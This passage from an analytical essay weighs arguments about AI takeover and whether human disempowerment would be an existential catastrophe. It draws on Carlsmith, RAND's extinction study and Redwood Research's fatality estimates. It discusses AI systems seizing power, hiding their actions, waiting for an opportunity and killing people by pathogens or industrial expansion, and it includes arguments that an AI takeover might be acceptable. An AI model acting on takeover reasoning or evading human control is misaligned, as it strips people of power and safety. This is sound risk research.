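The risk could also rise without any visible failures. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" path, on which many smaller problems gradually weaken economic and political institutions until some event causes a collapse that people can't reverse. After decades of this weakening, a society might not survive an incident that it could easily have contained when it was healthy.

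The last case in the table shows why a long period of safety is some evidence of continued safety. If people didn't know whether the yearly risk was 2% or zero, 50 years without a disaster would lower the probability that it was 2% from 50% to about 27%. But this assumes that a dangerous AI would be equally likely to act in any year. If it was waiting for a better opportunity, the quiet years would be much weaker evidence.

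The number of safeguards can also be misleading. If each of three independent safeguards had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three would fail would be only 0.1%. If all three relied on the same AI model or communications network, that chance could be close to 10%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also use a different standard from Carlsmith's. They count humanity as surviving if AI has political control but leaves people a good deal of personal autonomy. Premise 5 could be true in that world. To prevent disempowerment, oversight must therefore protect people's power as well as their lives and personal freedom.

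Dung objected that Cappelen and colleagues' list leaves out other ways to survive, such as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones, so their method gives only an upper limit on the risk. They agreed in principle and were happy to add this as a fifth possibility, but doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much.

### Reaching a state that stays safe

Lifland compares reaching a lasting safe state to playing a strategy board game, in which players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. His example is a world where the major AI developers have agreed to slow down, aligned AI systems without APS capabilities monitor for dangerous new systems, and researchers use the extra time to work on alignment.

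He thinks people underestimate the risk partly because they tend to consider whether one particular AI, or group of AIs, would take over, but safety requires that nobody ever deploys one that would. If preventing every such deployment is very hard, a premise may deserve a very high probability.

Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys AI that would disempower it. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future was too broad a task, since misuse of aligned AI or dangers unrelated to AI could also prevent one. Lifland replied that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. He seems right, since a world could be safe from AI takeover and still be poor or badly governed.

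If people are aiming for a stable state, containment only has to last until they reach it. For example, if the risk of losing control was 1% each year, and people who avoided this had a 10% chance each year of reaching permanent safety, the chance that they would lose control first would be only about 9%. But if containment made them comfortable enough to stop looking for something better, the risk would keep accumulating every year.

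People could also prepare to recover if containment failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent backups, other means of communication and procedures for running essential services without AI. To prevent a gradual loss of power, people would need to keep their own expertise and the practical ability to take decisions back from AI. These preparations would have to be made before a crisis and would help much less if they relied on the systems that had failed.

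Better prevention could raise the probability of premise 5 while making the world safer, because the premise covers only cases in which AI has already caused great damage. Suppose misaligned AI causes a trillion dollars of damage in 10 out of 100 possible futures, and humans permanently lose power in two of those 10. The probability of premise 5 is then 20%. If better security prevents six of the recoverable disasters and one of the permanent ones, the total risk of permanent disempowerment falls from 2% to 1%, but the probability of premise 5 rises to 33%.

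## Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe

Premise 6 applies to worlds in which nearly all humans have already permanently lost power. Carlsmith gives it a 95% probability but admits that he hasn't thought about it very much, and several reviewers gave it a much lower probability.

People who ask how bad such a world would be may want to know whether AI would kill people, whether the survivors would live well, or whether the long-term future would lose most of its value. A world could be bad in some of these ways but not others, as these invented cases show.

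| What happens after AI takes over | Do people die? | Do the survivors live well? | Does the future lose most of its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone and fill the galaxy with computers that click on adverts | Everyone | Nobody survives | Yes |
| AI systems leave people the Earth and fill the rest of the galaxy with the same computers | No | Yes | Yes, if most of the value lay in what people could have done in space |
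| AI systems strip the Earth for materials and keep a few million people in shelters | Nearly everyone | No | Yes |
| AI systems kill half of humanity in a war, then build a civilization of happy, conscious minds that treats the survivors kindly | Half | Yes | Perhaps not |

The second case might be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense even though nobody dies, while the last might not be one even though it includes by far the deadliest war in history.

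Public estimates of AI risk often mix these questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that insiders usually give their estimates as "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some mean extinction by "doom" and others mean something broader, so two people who both say 20% may expect very different things.

### What counts as humanity's potential

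Ord's definition refers to the destruction of humanity's potential, and both "humanity" and "potential" are harder to pin down than they look.

Ord counts new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to as part of "humanity". (A moral agent is roughly someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them.) This makes sense for distant descendants who have changed their genes so much that they belong to another species, since few people would call that a catastrophe merely because no *Homo sapiens* remained. But AI systems that seized the world might also be moral agents, in which case "humanity" in Ord's sense would still be in charge.

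Ord deliberately doesn't say how to measure humanity's potential, but he mentions two approaches, which Carlsmith quotes. One uses the value of the best future still open to humanity. The other accounts for how hard each future is to reach, for example by using the average value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

Suppose the best future is worth 100, and an AI that has taken over will use all its resources on projects worth 1. On the first approach, humanity has lost no potential, because the AI could in principle still build the better future.

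The second approach works better if "humanity" means the people who lost power, because even their best policy would now lead to a future worth about 1. But if the AI is a moral agent, it is part of "humanity" too, and the best policy is for it to build the future worth 100. Taken literally, Ord's definition could then imply that takeover by moral agents destroys no potential, however badly they intend to use their power. It's hard to believe he meant this.

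Carlsmith avoids the problem by asking how civilization could realistically develop, but this requires an estimate of how well people would have done without the takeover. Suppose the AI's future is worth 40. If people would otherwise have achieved 80, the takeover destroys half the value of the future. If war, cruelty or stagnation would have limited them to 45, it destroys a ninth. AI takeover will therefore seem less catastrophic to someone who is more pessimistic about humanity.

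Nobody can measure these values, so a probability for premise 6 is partly a prediction about your own judgement. Carlsmith suggests making this clearer by asking what you would conclude after thinking about the question for six months.

Bostrom has a different definition, which Bales quotes. It covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically destroys the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for "future desirable development". AI built on Earth is presumably Earth-originating intelligent life, so whether disempowerment meets this definition depends on whether the future AI builds is desirable, not on whether AI counts as part of humanity.

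### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

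| Method | What the team concluded | What would make it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not enough, even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads | People are too numerous and too spread out, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland |
| Engineered diseases | A plausible threat, if AI spread several pathogens that together killed nearly everyone they infected | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
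| Heating the planet | Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would | The AI would have to organise production on a huge scale without international monitors stopping it |

Killing the last survivors is much harder than killing most people. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995% of eight billion people to leave only 4,000.

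The team also listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and concluded that it would fail without all four: the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep going without human support. According to The Sociable's summary, the report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access and authority.

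This is somewhat reassuring about an AI that attacks a world people still run, but premise 6 is about what happens after AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone. By then the AI would probably control the important factories and weapons, be able to manage without human workers, and have little need for secrecy. One argument in the discussion around Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* is that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as genocides carried out without advanced technology show. The AI also wouldn't need to hurry. A village that had isolated itself from a pandemic might be safe for a few years, but the AI could keep searching for centuries.

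People have driven many species extinct by clearing land, without wanting to kill them. An AI that ran the world's industry might similarly cause human extinction without aiming to. After a takeover, human survival would therefore depend mostly on whether the AI cared enough to avoid killing people.

### Whether AI would spare people

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He excludes cases where the systems acquire power by trading with people and mostly keeping their side of the deals. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

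Greenblatt's definitions affect these numbers. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone so much, without their informed consent, that they effectively become a different person. He counts it as extinction only if the takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years.

| Cause of death | Greenblatt's guess at the chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |
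| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| AI that wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |

Together these give an extinction risk of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people would die, so the average share of people who die across all cases is about half.

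Industrial expansion is the largest risk of extinction. An AI that wanted as much energy and material as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, and people would die as a side effect. But Greenblatt thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough for it to keep people alive.

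He gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least this slight preference. It might have developed some concern for people during training, or someone else, such as aliens it met later, might pay it to keep them alive. He also considers *acausal trade*, in which agents that can't communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same.

A slight preference could still be too weak to save people. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss, or it might be racing against other AI systems and fall behind if it stopped to protect anyone. It might also never act on the preference, since people and organisations are usually bad at pursuing very small priorities. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a failure at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight preference exists and is enough. He then lowers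 his estimate of the risk further because the AI might care much more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly.

A weaker AI might kill more people during a takeover than a stronger one, because it would be less sure of winning while they were alive. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might spare people if it still needed human allies.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little about human survival at no more than 10–15%. The reader mainly argued that getting an AI to care about people for their own sake would require alignment to go very well, in which case there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. If the AI did keep some concern for people, it would probably be distorted, and the AI could satisfy it with crude simulated humans who constantly praised its work. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% would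 make extinction by far the most likely outcome.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that had taken over would be generous. It is a weaker reason to rule out the AI caring enough about people to give them a billionth of its resources, because training that failed to make it safe could still leave it with some slight concern for them. But nobody has good evidence about how often that would happen, and Axios is right that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction.

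Greenblatt thinks that on most worldviews, people should act in much the same way whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because in both cases humans would lose power and the long-term future would probably be much worse. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, but anyone who cares mainly about the people alive now, including their own children, should find the difference enormous.

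### How the survivors might live

An AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive using as few resources as possible. According to Redwood Research, it might destroy the biosphere and move people into shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth. How well people lived would therefore depend on exactly what the AI cared about. An AI that wanted humans to exist might choose whichever option used the fewest resources, while one that wanted them to have good lives by their own standards might leave them the planet.

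Bales gives a reason why AI systems might control people only temporarily. A weak AI couldn't dominate humanity, and a very strong one would have little to gain from human workers or fear from human resistance. AI systems would have the strongest reason to force people to obey at intermediate levels of capability, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". Once they became more capable than that, they might leave people alone, particularly if their goals were narrow.

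This could make life much better for the survivors, and premise 5 might be false if they regained real power. But an AI with no use for people would have one less reason to avoid harming them.

### Why the future might lose most of its value

Even if people lived well on Earth, AI systems might use nearly everything else for purposes that people consider worthless. Carlsmith worries that most goals have little to do with what people care about, though he doesn't expect the systems' purposes to be evil. An AI whose goal was to get clicks on a website, for example, would value friendship or music only if they produced clicks.

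Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goals could be. Carlsmith's example is suicide chess, in which the player tries to lose. Making a suicide-chess program more intelligent would make it better at losing. It might also learn what people mean by "good" and "right", but this wouldn't change its goal to winning or to reducing poverty.

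However, the thesis is only about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith acknowledges that intelligent systems might still tend towards similar goals in practice. So although intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, we can't conclude from the thesis that an AI's values would be bad.

To argue that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith relies partly on *value fragility*, the idea that very few goals, pursued to an extreme, would lead to a future people liked. For example, wanting people to live as long as possible is a good value, but an AI that cared about nothing else might keep everyone sedated in hospital beds for centuries. Carlsmith thinks important questions about value fragility remain open. Humans also disagree about values, and it isn't obvious how bad a future guided by someone else's values would be.

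The size of the loss also depends on how value grows with resources. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If people kept only the Sun and its planets, and value were proportional to resources, they would keep at most a hundred-billionth of the value they might have had. But someone might think that one flourishing planet is enough to achieve most of what is worth achieving, or that it's no loss if people who could have lived in other star systems never exist. Someone with either view could agree with Carlsmith about everything the AI would do and still reject premise 6.

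### AI systems that might use the future well

Some people are more optimistic about what AI systems would do with their power. One possible reason is that intelligent minds eventually discover what is right and act on it. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner pointed out that evolution, though crude, produced humans with a sophisticated morality, and asked why AI training couldn't do the same. He thought a smarter AI would be more likely than people to know what is right. He couldn't see how to distinguish the AI's situation from humanity's, so he would halve the probability of catastrophe.

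Carlsmith replied that the right values for humans to pursue depend closely on what humans happen to care about, and that he wouldn't expect an AI to share these values by default. He asked whether Aschenbrenner really expected an AI trained to maximise clicks to end up with something like human morality and, if not, whether he considered its values as worthy as his own. Carlsmith thought that anyone who considered them equally worthy would be close to giving up on morality altogether.

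Aschenbrenner could still be right if moral truth doesn't depend on what humans care about. But the AI would have to discover that truth and want to act on it. People often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and a much more intelligent AI might do the same.

Intelligent agents might also learn to cooperate because it benefits them, but premise 6 applies only once humans are disempowered, when they may have nothing left to offer AIs or threaten them with. Carlsmith adds that the atrocities committed by intelligent, strategic humans aren't comforting.

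Garfinkel suggested a different kind of convergence in his review for Open Philanthropy. If some kinds of AI keep outcompeting others, future AI systems may end up with the same competitive traits whether or not people solve alignment. Carlsmith found this possibility helpful to keep in mind. It would mean that people lose less in a takeover, but mainly because they might end up with a future they hadn't wanted even if they kept their power. If they could agree to limit the competition, they would still lose a great deal in a takeover.

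AI systems might also be conscious and enjoy their lives. Someone who thinks pleasure is equally valuable in any mind might consider a galaxy full of happy AI systems a very good outcome, even if the systems spent their time on something pointless. But nobody knows which systems, if any, would be conscious, or whether their experiences would be pleasant. Greenblatt warns that goals picked up in training could lead to a universe somewhat worse than an empty one.

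Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asks in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* which AI systems people should be happy to see flourish even though they don't share human preferences. He calls such a system a "good successor", and treats whether an AI is one as a separate question from whether people should care about its welfare. A cruel dictator, for example, can suffer and deserves some concern for that, but would still be a terrible choice to run the world. Evidence that AI systems were conscious would therefore be a good reason to treat them well, but it wouldn't be enough to show that they would use the galaxy well.

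Partial alignment might help the survivors far more than it would help the long-term future. Greenblatt calls a motivation to keep people alive "large" if it is at least about one part in a thousand. A thousandth of the galaxy's resources could give everyone on Earth a wonderful life. But if AI systems wasted the rest and value were proportional to resources, the future would lose 99.9% of its value.

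### Whether the AI's values would be only slightly wrong

Aschenbrenner also argued that an AI that people failed to stop would probably be only subtly misaligned. If its goals were terrible, people would fight hard and probably win, as they did against the Nazis. They would be more likely to give way to an AI whose goals seemed tolerable. He imagined one that maximised GDP, which would understand what GDP really was and so wouldn't falsify the statistics, but might neglect things like opera. He compared the most likely result to your least favourite political party taking office.

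He didn't think human society was very well aligned either. He thought that people already do something like maximising GDP, and that an AI that did so consistently might even be better, for example because it would be more likely to settle space.

The strength of this argument depends on how well people can stop the worst systems. Suppose half of the AI systems that seek power have mild goals and half have terrible ones, and people stop 20% of the mild systems. If they also stop 90% of the terrible ones, 89% of the remaining systems are mild. If they stop only 30% of the terrible ones, 53% are mild.

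Carlsmith replied in the Open Philanthropy review that Aschenbrenner overestimated how easily people could stop a misaligned AI. He thought that in most worlds where the first five premises are true, people would have wanted to stay in power but been unable to. He also expected that maximising GDP would break the connection between GDP and human welfare. For example, two companies owned by AI systems could sell each other more and more services while people got nothing.

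Premise 4 makes Aschenbrenner's argument weaker still. By the time premise 6 applies, AI systems have sought power in ways that caused a trillion dollars of damage. Mildly misaligned systems could do that too, especially if there were very many of them, but it would be odd for the damage to make us more confident that the systems' values were nearly right.

His two doubts are consistent, though. If people could easily stop dangerous AI, premise 5 would be unlikely, and the few systems that did take over would probably be ones people hadn't tried very hard to stop. Someone who comes to think AI is harder to stop than Aschenbrenner believed should usually raise their probabilities for both premises.

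### Whether people should have given AI more power

Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these worlds people should have given AI systems power but hadn't. Garfinkel described how this might happen in his review for Open Philanthropy. People might enslave AI systems, create ones that suffer, or keep their numbers far below what would be morally ideal. If people were also so unwilling to give up power that they would only lose it by accident, he thought accidental disempowerment might be better than none.

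He also suggested that human values might get worse through random drift. In that case, the present generation might do better by accidentally creating a benign AI dictator than by leaving the future to its descendants.

Carlsmith thinks that sophisticated AI systems might have a just claim to autonomy and political rights, and that using and training them could do them serious harm. He sees this as another reason to care about alignment, because relying on a system that wants to help is more acceptable than forcing one that doesn't. He admits that people have very little idea which systems deserve what kind of moral concern.

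But even if people were mistreating AI systems, an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily be good. Freeing slaves from their owners' power doesn't require permanently depriving nearly everyone else of power. The AI systems that took over also might not be the ones people had mistreated, and they might treat other AI systems just as badly. Garfinkel's argument is most convincing if people would otherwise have created suffering on an enormous scale and would never have changed their minds.

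### Catastrophic or merely wrong

Carlsmith claims only that any sharing of power with AI should be humans' own informed choice, not that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. This makes an unintentional loss of power objectionable, but not necessarily catastrophic. In one possible history, people study AI minds for a century, hold a long public debate and vote to give AI systems most of the galaxy. In another, the same systems seize the same share. Both histories lead to the same flourishing civilization, in which people live equally well. The seizure would be a serious wrong, but if the first history isn't an existential catastrophe, it's hard to see why the second would be, unless most of the future's value comes from people having chosen it.

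Choosing deliberately still matters a great deal because it gives people a chance to reject bad successors. Suppose only one AI system in 20 would use the future well, and people have a test that passes 90% of the good systems and 10% of the bad ones. A system that seized power without being tested would have a 5% chance of being good, while one that passed the test would have about a 32% chance. People could then run more tests, or decide that 32% was too low and keep their power for now.

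Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks that handing the future to AI wouldn't automatically mean doom, but that doom would then be very hard to avoid, especially if people lost control unintentionally.

A deliberate choice to give up power could be catastrophic too. People might study AI minds for a century, still misunderstand them, and permanently give everything to the wrong ones. They could reduce this risk by giving up power gradually, while they can still take it back.

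### Kinds of disempowerment that might not be catastrophic

Bales mostly sets aside how bad each of his three kinds of disempowerment would be, but the differences between them matter for premise 6. For instance, AI systems might have illegitimate power over people without ever using it. He allows that this could count as domination, since the systems could overrule people at any time. If the systems never did, people might still live well and settle the galaxy. People would have a good reason to object to their position, but the future wouldn't have lost most of its value.

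Permanent incapacitation would be much worse, because nearly everyone would lose the ability to build a decent life. It would be a disaster for humans on any reasonable view. To deny that it would be an existential catastrophe, someone would have to believe that the AI systems' own civilization was valuable enough to make up for it.

Disenfranchisement is the hardest to judge. If people keep the Earth but have no say over the rest of the galaxy, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI systems do there and how much value lies in space. Bales also points out that a loss of human control isn't always the same kind of loss, since the one who loses control of a society might be a cruel dictator rather than its citizens. And humans could go extinct without complete disenfranchisement if they left a plan for civilization that AI systems then carried out.

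Suppose that 30% of the worlds in which premise 5 is true involve milder losses of power, with a 40% chance of being catastrophic, and that the other 70% have a 95% chance. The probability of premise 6 would then be 78.5%, close to Garfinkel's 75%. Excluding the milder cases from the definition of disempowerment would raise it back to 95%, but would also lower Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 to 28%. The probability of both premises together would fall from about 31% to 27%, because the milder cases that are catastrophic would no longer be counted.
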